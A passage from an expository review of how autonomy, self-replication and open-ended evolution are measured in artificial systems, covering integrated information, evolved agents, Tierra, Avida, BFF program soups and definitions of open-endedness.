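The network could also regulate itself. Earlier researchers had found four proteins that an experimenter could hold fixed to make every starting state lead to completed division. Marshall and colleagues found a group of three proteins, two of them among those four, whose combined effect pushed the four towards the required values without an experimenter's intervention.

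Marshall and colleagues then analysed a stripped-down "backbone" of the network, with just enough connections to produce the same nine states in the same order. It had a Φ of 0. Its largest integrated group had six proteins and formed a distinct whole in only three of the eight states. They conclude that a system can perform a function without being autonomous.

The comparison doesn't quite hold behaviour constant, though. The two networks match along the normal cycle, but they can respond differently to a disturbance, because the full network has connections missing from the backbone that help it recover. Φ may therefore reflect a difference in how the networks would respond to disturbances, as well as in how they produce the normal cycle.

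### Agents that learned to follow a path

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared many of these measures on simulated agents. Each agent had four or five sensors, three motor units and up to four hidden units. The units were either on or off and followed fixed logical rules. Mutation and selection shaped both the rules and the connections, so agents could evolve different wiring for the same task.

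The agents had to follow a winding path on which symbols marked left and right turns. They earned points for each new location on the path and for finishing early, and lost a quarter of a point for each step off it. There were three versions of the task:

- **Fixed symbols:** 0 always meant left and 1 always meant right.
- **Two changing symbols:** the meanings of 0 and 1 were assigned at random in each trial, so an agent had to discover and remember them.
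- **Four changing symbols:** the same, but with four possible symbols.

Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each version of the task, for 50,000 generations with fixed symbols and 150,000 with changing ones, and took one agent from the end of each run. All 50 agents that evolved with fixed symbols completed every path, as did 31 of the 50 that evolved with two changing symbols and 16 of the 50 that evolved with four. These 97 agents also completed two new paths. Those that evolved with fixed symbols used about 1.9 hidden units on average, and the others used about 3.4.

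Albantakis calculated A from the last four sensor readings rather than the full environment. A was close to 0 for agents with fixed symbols and about 1 bit for those with changing ones. With two changing symbols, the extra bit probably recorded which symbol meant left. Agents with four symbols probably didn't need more memory, because none of them used both of the sensors needed to tell all four apart, and two used neither.

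Within each version of the task, A hardly varied from one agent to another. Other measures did separate agents that performed equally well:

| Measure | Data used | Differences between tasks | Differences within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recorded activity | About 0 or 1 bit, depending on the need for memory | Very small |
| Predictive information | Recorded activity | All three averages differed | Highest in agents with loops between units |
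| Causal version of A | Interventions | Higher when the task required memory | Large |
| Φ | Interventions | Highest on average with two changing symbols | Always 0 without loops between units |
| Hidden units' share in causing actions | Interventions | Small | Large |

The causal version of A correlated at 0.70 with the ordinary one, so they overlap but aren't interchangeable. The hidden units' share in causing actions didn't correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. Non-trivial closure and information flow differed little between tasks. Both are supposed to measure some kind of closure, as is Φ, but neither was clearly related to Φ, so an agent can be closed in one sense and open in another.

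All 97 agents succeeded, but they didn't all behave alike. Albantakis notes that some coped with changing symbols by using extra steps instead of memory, and takes the spread in the hidden units' share as a sign of different strategies. Some of the variation within a task may therefore come from behaviour as well as wiring.

### Whether memory counts

The extra bit in A is a problem for the measure, because A might fall to zero if a researcher had a long enough record of the agent's sensors. An agent learns the meaning of a symbol from its environment, so the researcher could use that record to work out what the agent remembers.

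The same thing happens with a device that displays each coin toss two steps late. The first of its two cells takes the latest toss, and the second takes whatever was in the first. If a researcher records only the latest toss, A is 1 bit, because the device's state contains the toss before that. If the researcher records the last two tosses, A is 0 for the same device.

Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also called *Autonomy*, closely links autonomy to memory. Albantakis points out that with a long enough history, A may measure only random noise in the system's own units. But she argues that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings and shouldn't be discounted altogether. This seems right. A person who acts on something they learned last year is more independent of the present moment than one who reacts only to what is in front of them, even though both got their information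 from outside. Choosing how many past steps to include therefore means choosing what kind of independence to measure, and researchers should report that number with the result.

### Whether wiring should count

Albantakis concludes that implementation matters, so two systems with the same behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. Her agents don't test this cleanly, but the delay device can. Here are two ways to build it, where ⊕ stands for exclusive-or and both cells start at 0:

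```
         next first cell            next second cell (displayed)
chain    toss                       first
loop     toss ⊕ first ⊕ second      first ⊕ second
```

Both versions display each coin toss two steps late. In the chain, the second cell never affects the first. The cells in the loop affect each other, so they count as a unified whole under a measure of mutual connection. But the loop is no freer from its environment than the chain. An experimenter can set its cells to any values, but two steps later they depend only on the coin. Feedback between parts therefore isn't enough to make a system determine its own states.

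The wiring does make a difference when there is a fault. If a fault flips the displayed cell, the chain produces one wrong output and the loop produces two. Such differences could matter a great deal for a system that has to survive. This suggests that wiring is relevant to autonomy because it affects how a system responds to damage and disturbance, which ordinary behaviour may never reveal.

Others see an advantage in a measure that ignores wiring. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, recall an early suggestion that non-trivial closure might identify systems that model their environment, whatever their internal structure and whether or not they contain explicit representations. Such a measure would be useful for comparing a brain with a bacterium, since the two have almost no wiring in common.

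### Recent measures

Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025) object in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* that measures based on observed data depend on a system's initial state. They propose a causal measure called flexibility. To calculate it, a researcher sets the system and the environment to every combination of states equally often, measures how much the two together determine the system's next state, and subtracts what each determines alone.

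The four one-bit systems score 0, 0, 0 and 1 for flexibility, with the exclusive-or bit getting the maximum and the flipping bit getting zero. Flexibility is non-trivial closure with the sign reversed, calculated for these experimental conditions, so whatever lowers a system's score on one measure raises it on the other.

Yang and colleagues measured flexibility in 63 models of gene regulation from animals, plants, fungi and bacteria. Among three-gene circuits, feedback loops scored highest, which fits their known role in helping cells cope with changing conditions. But flexibility measures only whether a response depends on the system and the environment jointly, so a system can be flexible without benefiting from its response, as with the exclusive-or bit and the coin.

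The plasma study by Hinrichs and colleagues includes a measure of closure with the opposite bias. They divide the system's predictive information by how much the environment predicts the system's next state, and then reduce the score almost to zero if the system and the environment share no information:

closure = [I(V(t);V(t+1)) / (I(E(t);V(t+1)) + ε)] × (1 − e^(−I(V(t);E(t))/ε)),

where ε is a small positive number. If the terms are ordinary mutual information and ε is 0.1, the bit that copies an alternating signal scores about 0.91 and the other three score 0. The penalty rightly excludes the isolated flipping bit, but the only bit to score well is one whose environment drives it completely. Hinrichs and colleagues wouldn't call that bit autonomous, because they also require a sustained supply of energy, among other conditions. Their formula can't do the work alone.

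Some recent papers use several measures instead of a single number. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a set of measures of agency that are meaningful only as a profile, and predicts that machines, cells and groups of cells will have different profiles. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) measures self-determination and under-determination separately, and tries both measures in the Game of Life.

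*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) gives AI agents that work with human supervisors a four-part profile. One part is the number of self-initiated messages divided by one plus the total number of self-initiated and human-directed messages. An agent with 30 self-initiated and 10 human-directed messages scores 30/41, or about 0.73. A program that sent an automatic alert every minute could score nearly 1 if its alerts counted as self-initiated.

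### Where the system ends

To use any of these measures, someone must decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to the environment, a distinction Bertschinger and colleagues call "seemingly innocent". Krakauer and colleagues hope to derive it from data. They propose adding variables to a candidate system one at a time and keeping those that increase its autonomy, preferably while reducing the flow of information from outside. They argue that counting a second animal's limbs as part of an organism would be unlikely to improve predictions of the organism.

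Their formulas, however, measure how well the enlarged system, including its limbs, predicts itself. They prove that neither predictive information nor A can fall when a system grows. If the system is a single flipping bit, adding a second, distant one raises both measures from 1 to 2. Information flow gives no warning of this, because it is zero before and after.

Φ avoids this mistake. The theory draws the boundary around the group of elements with the highest Φ. Marshall and colleagues admit that their yeast model is too small to show that this gives sensible results, since it doesn't include the cell membrane. They suggest that a fuller model might place the membrane outside the system, as a helpful background condition. That would contradict the theory of autopoiesis, in which a cell produces its own boundary. Calculating Φ also requires a lot of computation and a complete account of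 how the elements affect one another.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats the boundary as a modelling decision, and chooses the boundary that gives the highest scores for intelligence and consciousness. An error in the scores would therefore also produce a wrong boundary, and there would be nothing independent to check either against.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue in *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* that causal relations alone can't determine a system's boundary. They add the relation between a mechanism and the parts that make it up. In a self-determining system, a mechanism changes its own parts, and so changes how it will work in future. A robot whose movements altered the connection strengths in its controller might qualify. The flipping bit doesn't, because its rule never changes. The mechanism must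 have at least two independently adjustable parts, and everything on the resulting loops lies inside the boundary. This definition excludes the simple cases it should, but someone still has to decide which parts make up which mechanism, and the paper doesn't yet apply the idea to a real organism.

Moving patterns raise a further difficulty, because a glider soon leaves all its original cells behind. Doubrovinski therefore lets the boundary move. To find a region's descendant, he looks for a later region that is connected, is close to the smallest possible size, can be located by a short program, and preserves almost all the information in changes to the original region. If this later region did not have to be connected, half of one copy of a pattern and half of another could count as a single descendant. He calls a region autonomous if changes inside it affect its descendant but changes to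 a thin collar of cells around it have almost no effect on the descendant.

He tested this on a rule in which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1. The rule copies every pattern in four directions. For a square of 16 cells, changes to the collar had no effect on one of the copies at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, but at some other steps they contributed up to 16 bits. The result was the same whatever the square contained, so the rule has no naturally autonomous individuals.

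A membrane might create some autonomy, but simple versions fail. If the membrane is made of ordinary cell states, a random change will usually break it. If the automaton's rule makes it unbreakable, the boundary comes from the rule rather than from anything the system does. Doubrovinski concludes that the membrane must repair itself, and lists building such an automaton as an open problem. The 1974 model of autopoiesis has a self-repairing wall, but Doubrovinski's definitions don't cover it because they apply only to deterministic systems and the model's particles move at random.

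## Programs that copy themselves and evolve

Albantakis's agents evolved because her software scored them and copied the better ones. Programs that copy themselves don't need to be scored, because those that copy faster or more reliably take up more of the memory. To evolve, they must also make copies that vary, which Langton's loop does not.

### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray started from a replicator he had written himself. He wanted to create life rather than simulate it, and he counted a system as living if it could copy itself and evolve in an open-ended way. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes his system, Tierra, as a world where memory is the material and processor time is the energy.

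Tierra's programs share a memory of about 60,000 instructions on a virtual computer. Ray made the computer virtual partly so that no program could escape and spread like a virus, and partly because random changes to ordinary machine code almost always break it. His language has only 32 instructions. To jump to another piece of code, a program searches nearby memory for a marker, a short pattern of do-nothing instructions that complements a pattern of its own. Ray borrowed this idea from proteins, which interact through complementary shapes.

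The first program, or ancestor, has 80 instructions. It finds the markers at its start and end, works out its length, requests that much memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and divides. Only the program that owns a block of memory can write to it, but any program can read or run the code inside. Programs take turns on the processor. When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper removes programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that have made the most errors. Variation comes from random bit flips, both in memory and during copying.

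Parasites soon appeared, and Ray traced how a single flipped bit can create one. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and the end of the whole program with 1110. If a mutation turns the first marker into the second, the program measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lacks the copying routine. This offspring can't reproduce alone, but when it searches for the marker 1100, it may find one in a neighbour and use the neighbour's routine to copy itself.

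Evolution produced 79-instruction programs that resisted these parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite that got round the resistance. There were also "hyper-parasites". When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, it copied the hyper-parasite instead of itself. Later programs could reproduce only next to others like themselves, until cheats of 27 instructions exploited them. The programs also became more efficient. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

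Ray did not plan any of these strategies, but his rules made them possible. A 45-instruction parasite could survive only because programs could run each other's code and search for markers beyond their own memory.

### Avida

Programs in Tierra benefit from solving problems only if it helps them reproduce. Avida, a later system, gives programs extra running time for performing logic functions. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how evolution could produce a function that needs many instructions working together.

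Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program. It had 50 instructions: 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Programs got extra running time if they read two 32-bit strings and output the correct result of a logical operation. The language's only logical instruction was nand, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, so programs had to build all other operations from it. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions was EQU, which gives 1 wherever the two strings match. Performing it took at least five nands and made a program run 32 times as fast, whereas the easiest functions doubled its speed.

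EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them, although these populations produced more different programs on average. No particular simpler function was essential. When the researchers withheld the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

In one population, the researchers traced the entire line of descent. EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic change, in a program of 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 of these instructions destroyed the function, yet only a single mutation separated the program from its parent, which couldn't perform EQU. The mutation before that had cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When they reversed this harmful mutation, EQU disappeared.

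Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a good answer if the question is how complex organs evolve. But they chose the nine functions and the reward for each, so the programs that evolved to perform EQU were new solutions to a problem the experimenters had set.

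### Replicators that nobody wrote

In 1953, the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli had tried to do without a designed organism. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) describe his experiments and repeat some of them in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. Barricelli used a row of 512 cells, each empty or containing a number. At each step, a 3, for example, reappears three cells to the right, and a −3 three cells to the left. If a number lands where another number stood one step earlier, it makes a second copy, at a distance that the other number determines. Barricelli tried several rules for collisions, such as adding the two numbers or deleting both.

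Some numbers formed groups that reproduced together. Some groups were parasites that could multiply only near a host, and others repaired themselves after damage. But the rule makes individual numbers copy themselves, so the experiment is about how replicators combine into larger units rather than how replication begins.

In 1997, Hui-Hsien Chou and James Reggia produced self-copying loops on a grid that started without any. *Self-Replicating Structures* (Reggia, Lohn and Chou, 1998) reports a run on a grid of 40 by 40 cells, a quarter of which contained randomly placed components. By step 500, loops of 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 cells were copying themselves. Loops of up to 10 by 10 cells followed, but they had too little room and destroyed one another. The first loops formed by chance, but Chou and Reggia had written a rule that allowed loops of many sizes to copy themselves.

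Self-copying can also arise under a rule that nobody wrote by hand for that purpose. *Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures Emerge in a Binary Cellular Automaton* (Yang, 2023) reports self-copying clusters that form from sparse random starts in a two-state automaton whose rule came from artificial evolution. *Rethinking Self-Replication* (2025) notes that nobody has shown replicators arising spontaneously in the Game of Life.

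### "Computational Life"

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a computer's memory with random programs and let them run on one another. Their main language, BFF, extends a deliberately minimal language called Brainfuck. A BFF program is a row of bytes that serves as both its instructions and its memory, so it can rewrite itself as it runs. Two "heads" point to places in the row, and there are ten commands:

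```
<  >    move head 0 one place left or right
{  }    move head 1 one place left or right
-  +    subtract or add 1 at head 0
.       copy the byte at head 0 to head 1
,       copy the byte at head 1 to head 0
[  ]    repeat what is between the brackets
        while the byte at head 0 is not zero
```

A byte can have 256 values, and most of them do nothing when the computer reaches them. The standard experiment has a "soup" of 2¹⁷, or 131,072, programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, or epoch, the software does the following:

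1. It pairs programs at random and joins each pair into a row of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the row from the first byte until the program ends or the computer has read 8,192 characters.
3. It cuts the row in half and returns both halves to the soup, with whatever changes the run has made.

In most experiments, bytes also have a small chance of mutating. A program spreads only if running it writes its own bytes over its partner's, because the software never scores or copies programs.

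One replicator that arose in this way uses the loop `[{.>]`. Both heads start at the first byte. `{` moves head 1 left, wrapping it around to the far end of the joined row. Then `.` copies the first byte there, and `>` moves head 0 to the second byte. By repeating these steps, the program writes itself backwards into its partner. The backward copy also works, because the program's commands read the same in both directions.

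To detect a takeover, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues subtracted the soup's compressed size, in bits per byte, from the entropy of its individual bytes. Random bytes have an entropy of about 8 bits each and hardly compress, so a fresh soup scores about 0. A soup full of identical programs still has a varied mix of bytes, but it compresses to almost nothing, so it scores much higher. They counted a score of 1 or more as a takeover.

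The researchers also gave every byte a hidden tag that programs copied along with it. A soup started with about 8 million different tags. Without a takeover, the number gradually fell to about 3 million, whereas a takeover caused a sudden collapse to a few dominant tags. In one run, they used the tags to trace the first replicator to a single program at around epoch 2,355.

Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The researchers used further runs to test whether luck or mutation could explain this:

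| Experiment | Length in epochs | Share of runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random start, no mutation, fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random start, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| One hand-written replicator added | 128 | 22% |

The second row shows that replicators can arise without mutation. The last two rows suggest that few soups contained a replicator from the start, since a single replicator takes over within 128 epochs about a fifth of the time. A single replicator often fails because its partner's code may run first and destroy it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

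Replicators also arose in soups with other instruction sets, including a version of the language Forth, where they took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. They never arose in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and uses the result to determine which instruction runs next. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They devised a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none arose in billions of executions. In both versions, a hand-written replicator usually took over quickly, so SUBLEQ programs can copy themselves but are unlikely to start doing so by chance. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random program would have about one chance in 10⁶⁰ of being that replicator.

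### Finding a replicator and taking over

Two years later, members of the same team revised part of this account. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a program that could detect individual replicators, so they no longer had to wait for a takeover. This let them compare how many programs they had to check, on average, before finding the first one:

| Source of programs | Programs checked |
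|---|---|
| Running pairs of BFF programs | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, about half of whose bytes were commands | 450,000 |
| The same, but treating the value 64 as a command | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one program's length apart. Random mutation also beat pairing programs when the researchers favoured useful byte values, even if they changed only one byte in 200 at a time. Mutation was far slower when all byte values were equally likely.

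These results weaken the claim that interaction between programs is a particularly good way to discover replication. Running programs on one another does better than blind chance, but a better mixture of bytes provides much of the same benefit. The researchers could choose that mixture, though, only because they knew which bytes were commands. The control without mutation still shows that mutation isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that interaction is the fastest method.

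Replicators can take over only if programs interact, because a replicator can spread only by overwriting other programs. Knierim and colleagues also blocked programs from building long strings from pieces that earlier programs had copied. Replicators still appeared, but they did not take over the soup.

### Copying and solving problems together

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks to a similar soup. It uses the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor, and starts with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes. The programs are divided among 32 grids, and those on each grid are given a different polynomial to calculate, such as 2n or n³ + n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs have to multiply by repeated addition.

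Before a program runs with a partner, the software tests it on three random inputs from 0 to 15. If it fails, it gets to run with probability 0.3. If it passes, the probability is

1 − 0.3k/512,

where k is the average number of steps it used in the test. One evolved program for 2n took 55 steps, which gives a probability of about 0.97. A program that solves its task but can't copy itself gets more chances to run, but does not spread. Avida's reward is more direct, because it speeds up a program that already has copying commands.

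In experiments by Cicala and colleagues, random bytes evolved into programs that could copy themselves and solve tasks. The first successful replicators needed all 32 of their bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later replicators used LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left room for arithmetic. They took over even when there were no tasks, but more slowly. When the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions, programs evolved that copied one byte at a time in a loop. These consistently replaced the older replicators only when there were tasks to solve.

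The task reward brings back a fitness function, because programs that can copy themselves gain an advantage by giving the answers the researchers want. The researchers chose the polynomials, but not how programs copied themselves or which easier tasks would lead to harder ones. One partner in 20 came from anywhere in the population, so a solution to one task could spread to grids with other tasks. Without this exchange, programs solved nothing harder than linear polynomials, which fits the finding from Avida that complex functions build on simpler ones.

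Having to evolve copying made populations worse at solving problems. They solved each cubic task in 21 to 31% of runs when the software copied the programs, but in 4 to 7% when programs had to copy themselves. Programs copied by the software could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic, and they were always copied without errors. An engineer who only wanted polynomial solvers would do better to have the software do the copying.

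### How much the instruction set contributes

These experiments show that copying and selection can begin without a designed replicator, and in the original BFF soup they did so without a fitness function. But the designers supplied much of what copying requires. On the Z80, a working replicator can consist of two instructions totalling four bytes. The first sets the destination to the start of the partner program, and the second, LDIR, does the copying. The emulator, the software that imitates the processor, resets the other relevant values to zero before each run, so LDIR starts copying from the program's first byte and the program doesn't have to find its own beginning.

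The Forth version even has a single byte that copies itself into the partner. Such commands make the first replicator much more likely, and the failure of SUBLEQ suggests how much this matters. Still, copying does not depend on any one convenient command, since another method emerged in the Z80 programs without LDIR. Knierim and colleagues even blocked all copying while they searched for BFF replicators, so programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1. Replicators still appeared, though far more slowly, and they would need the ordinary copy commands to spread.

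The division into programs of equal length also helps, because it gives every replicator a target of the right size, but it isn't essential. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran BFF on one long row of 65,536 bytes with no separate programs, and replicators still arose. However, they had to start the two heads some distance apart, because otherwise very simple replicators without loops took over.

A system that can perform any computation does not necessarily support self-replication. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) constructs an automaton that can run any program but in which no pattern can keep multiplying non-trivially. Its calculations take place at moving points that halt if they meet or enter one another's territory, so although each can compute by itself, none can pass on the information needed to build another.

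Von Neumann's machine copies its description and also builds a new reader for it. In these soups, a BFF or Z80 program copies only the description, and the emulator reads every copy. A mutation can change how a program uses the commands, but not what the commands do. The experiments are therefore good evidence that heredity can start by chance where a reliable reader already exists, but they don't show how the reader could arise.

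### Whether evolving is enough for autonomy

In nature, mules are autonomous but can't evolve, and viruses evolve without being autonomous. The programs in these experiments are more like viruses, with the emulator as host. In Tierra, Ray's operating system protects each program's memory from being overwritten. Ray compares this protection to a cell membrane, but the program does nothing to maintain it.

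A BFF replicator has no such protection. If a mutation breaks it, it can't repair itself, though a working copy may later overwrite it. The population therefore maintains a pattern that no program can maintain alone. The population is a better candidate for self-maintenance than any one program, but does nothing to keep the computer running.

Some of the Z80 programs evolved a simple form of regulation. During the test, one of the processor's storage locations contains the input, which is usually not zero. When two programs run together, it always contains zero. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that checked this value and stopped early only during the test, where extra steps would reduce their chances of running. Nobody wrote this check, and it helped the programs that had it to spread, so it has a purpose in the modest sense that any useful evolved instruction does. But the researchers'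 formula set the penalty for extra steps, and a program that took them would stay intact and just get fewer chances to run.

In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), programs must solve tasks together to earn energy, so their survival depends more closely on what they do. Self-copying programs evolved strategies that did not destroy their partners, even though both copying and cooperating took several steps of computation. A program that stops working stops earning the energy it needs to survive. That energy is still an allowance from the experimenters' software, not the electricity the program runs on.

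## Whether software can go on producing novelty

The self-copying programs of Tierra, Avida and "Computational Life" evolved tricks that nobody had planned, but this doesn't show that they would have kept doing so. Artificial life researchers call a system open-ended if it can keep producing new kinds of things instead of settling into a stable state, though they disagree about what counts as new.

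### Four definitions

One approach is to count adaptations. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) gives each component of an evolving system, such as a gene or a species, a counter that rises for as long as the component survives. Some components survive by luck, so the researchers also run a "shadow" of the system in which reproduction is random. A component that outlasts those in the shadow is probably useful. Three statistics describe the system: how many different components it contains, how often new ones pass the shadow's level, and how high the counters are on average. In the highest class, called unbounded, new adaptations keep arriving while diversity grows without limit.

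In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley reports that Bedau and colleagues argued that the fossil record showed unbounded activity and that no known artificial system did. Maley then wrote a series of toy models, the last of which passed the test for unbounded activity. The models were so unimpressive that Maley concluded open-endedness must involve more than the test's statistics measure.

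A second definition requires complexity to keep growing. Whether software meets it depends heavily on how complexity is measured. A longer object isn't necessarily more intricate, and measuring complexity by the length of the shortest description would rate a random string as highly complex, because it has no description shorter than itself.

Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues proposed a third definition in 2016, based on what an observer would have to change to describe the novelty. A model describes what a system can contain and how it behaves, and a metamodel supplies the concepts for building such models. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, gives examples from simulated creatures. Longer limbs need only a new value in the existing model. If every creature had previously crawled like a snake, legs would need a new model, though the concept of "moving forward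 over land" would still cover them. Flight needs a new concept in the metamodel. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) explains that Banzhaf and colleagues exclude changes within an existing model because any dynamical system produces them. Taylor includes them because a fixed space of possibilities can be too large for evolution ever to exhaust.

The fourth definition relies on an observer who tries to predict the system's output. For Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t,T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

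- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]. Something harder to predict is always on the way.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]. Seeing more of the past always helps.

The observer can also be a machine. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a model trained on images and text to search for simulations in which each new image differs as much as possible from the most similar earlier one.

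### A random-number generator, a counter and the biosphere

A definition of open-endedness should include life on Earth, which is the main reason anyone thinks open-endedness is possible. It should exclude a program that prints random numbers and one that counts up from 1 for ever.

| Definition | Random numbers | Counting upwards | Biosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| New adaptations | No | No | Yes |
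| Growing complexity | No, if each number has the same length | Yes, very slowly | Apparently |
| New models or concepts | No | No | Yes |
| Surprising yet learnable | Not for long | Depends on the observer | Plausibly |

Both programs fail the adaptation test because nothing in them survives by being useful. The counter passes the complexity test because its numbers get longer without limit. A million takes 20 binary digits, for example, and a billion takes 30. To exclude the counter, the test would have to measure the complexity of its rule, which never changes, instead of its output.

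Hughes and colleagues illustrate the random numbers with a television that shows only static. Once an observer has learned how often each shade appears, there is nothing left to learn, and pictures further in the future are no harder to predict than the next one. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the output stays surprising but cannot be learned, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

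Whether the counter is open-ended depends on the observer. An observer who works out the rule "add one" never makes another error, so for this observer the counter isn't novel. But a cruder observer might always predict the last number it saw. After t items, its error for item T is T − t. This error grows as T increases and shrinks as t increases, so both conditions hold, and the counter is open-ended for this observer. Hughes and colleagues require only that the observer choose its measure of error before knowing anything about the system, which this one can do. Their definition therefore needs a capable observer, and they treat humans as the most important kind.

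Nobody can calculate the average errors for the biosphere, because that would require many copies of Earth. It still seems reasonable that new species continue to surprise biologists, and that knowing about older species helps them understand the new ones.

### Whether a finite program must run out

A closed deterministic program with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, because it has a finite number of possible states and the same sequence follows each time it returns to one. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) applies this to cellular automata. A row of w two-state cells has 2^w configurations, so under a fixed rule it repeats after at most 2^w steps.

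The finite number of configurations is rarely the limit that matters. The row of 149 cells that Mitchell and colleagues used to study the edge of chaos has about 7 × 10⁴⁴ configurations. A computer performing a billion steps a second would need more than a billion billion times the age of the universe to visit them all. Most rules repeat a configuration much sooner, but even that can take a long time. If a rule sent each configuration to a randomly chosen one, the first repeat would typically come after about 3 × 10²² steps, or a million years at the same speed.

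A system can also avoid repetition without doing anything interesting. A 149-digit binary counter visits all its configurations before it repeats, but its behaviour is no more interesting at the end than at the start. Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish systems that are open-ended in theory from those that produce enough novelty in practice, and only the second kind can exist in a finite computer.

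Adams and colleagues look for a way around this limit by dividing a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that can change the organism's rule. They call the organism's evolution unbounded if it goes longer without repeating than it could in isolation, and innovative if no single fixed rule could have produced its history. For example, in a system with six states, the sequence 3, 5, 6, 6, 4 is innovative because state 6 leads first to itself and then to 4.

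Researchers have tried three ways of changing the rules of small automata treated as organisms. Changes that depended on the organism's own state gave the best results, and only this method kept working as the automata grew. But choosing a new rule at random at every step could also produce sequences that no fixed rule allows, so definitions of novelty based on such sequences are better at detecting outside influence than at detecting anything interesting. The organism and its environment together still form a finite system, which must eventually repeat if it is closed and deterministic.

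### Why artificial evolution stalls

If the number of states doesn't stop these systems from producing novelty, something about how people build them must. Taylor first considers a fixed standard of success. When individuals don't affect one another and the same test always decides which of them reproduce, a population improves until it reaches the best design within reach, then stays there. Organisms can keep one another evolving if they change the conditions that others face, as predators and prey do.

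Novelty can also end because the environment has no new challenges left to offer. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. It kept acquiring surprising new skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. POET, a system in which the terrain evolves together with the agents that cross it, would stall once its agents could cross every terrain its code can describe.

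Taylor's most useful point is that arms races and changing environments keep a population exploring but don't add to the possibilities it can explore. In nature, the extra possibilities were already in physics and chemistry, because every physical part has many properties. Feathers that keep an animal warm also push against the air. A property that natural selection had not acted on can therefore become useful and make a new way of life possible. In most artificial worlds, an instruction does only what the programmer defined.

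Such worlds also rarely allow new kinds of unit. Cells joined to form animals, which can do things no cell can, whereas joining batteries only makes a stronger battery. Taylor suggests giving programs a richer world, or connecting them to a source of possibilities that nobody built for them, such as the internet. In 1969, the biologist Conrad Waddington had asked for something more radical. In a passage Taylor quotes, he says new mutations must "actually be able to rewrite the programmes" and not only insert new values into them.

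### Hash Chemistry

Most evolutionary programs can score only the kind of individual their programmer had in mind. Hiroki Sayama designed Hash Chemistry to remove this restriction. It uses a hash function, which turns input of any length into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The program can therefore score one particle, a pair or a cluster of thousands by the same method.

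This greatly enlarges the space of possibilities, which Sayama calls a "cardinality leap". With 1,000 types of particle, there are 1,000 single particles, 500,500 pairs and about 167 million groups of three, even if their arrangement doesn't matter. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new group beats a score of 0.9 one time in ten and a score of 0.999 one time in a thousand. Improvements become rarer, but there are always more combinations to try in larger groups.

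Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, review the different versions and run new experiments on the latest one. In it, an individual is a cluster of touching occupied cells on a square grid. Each contest works like this:

1. Pick two occupied cells at random and find the cluster that each belongs to.
2. Calculate the hash score of each cluster.
3. Copy the higher-scoring cluster over the position of the other. During copying, each cell has a 0.1% chance of dying and a 0.2% chance of changing to a random type.

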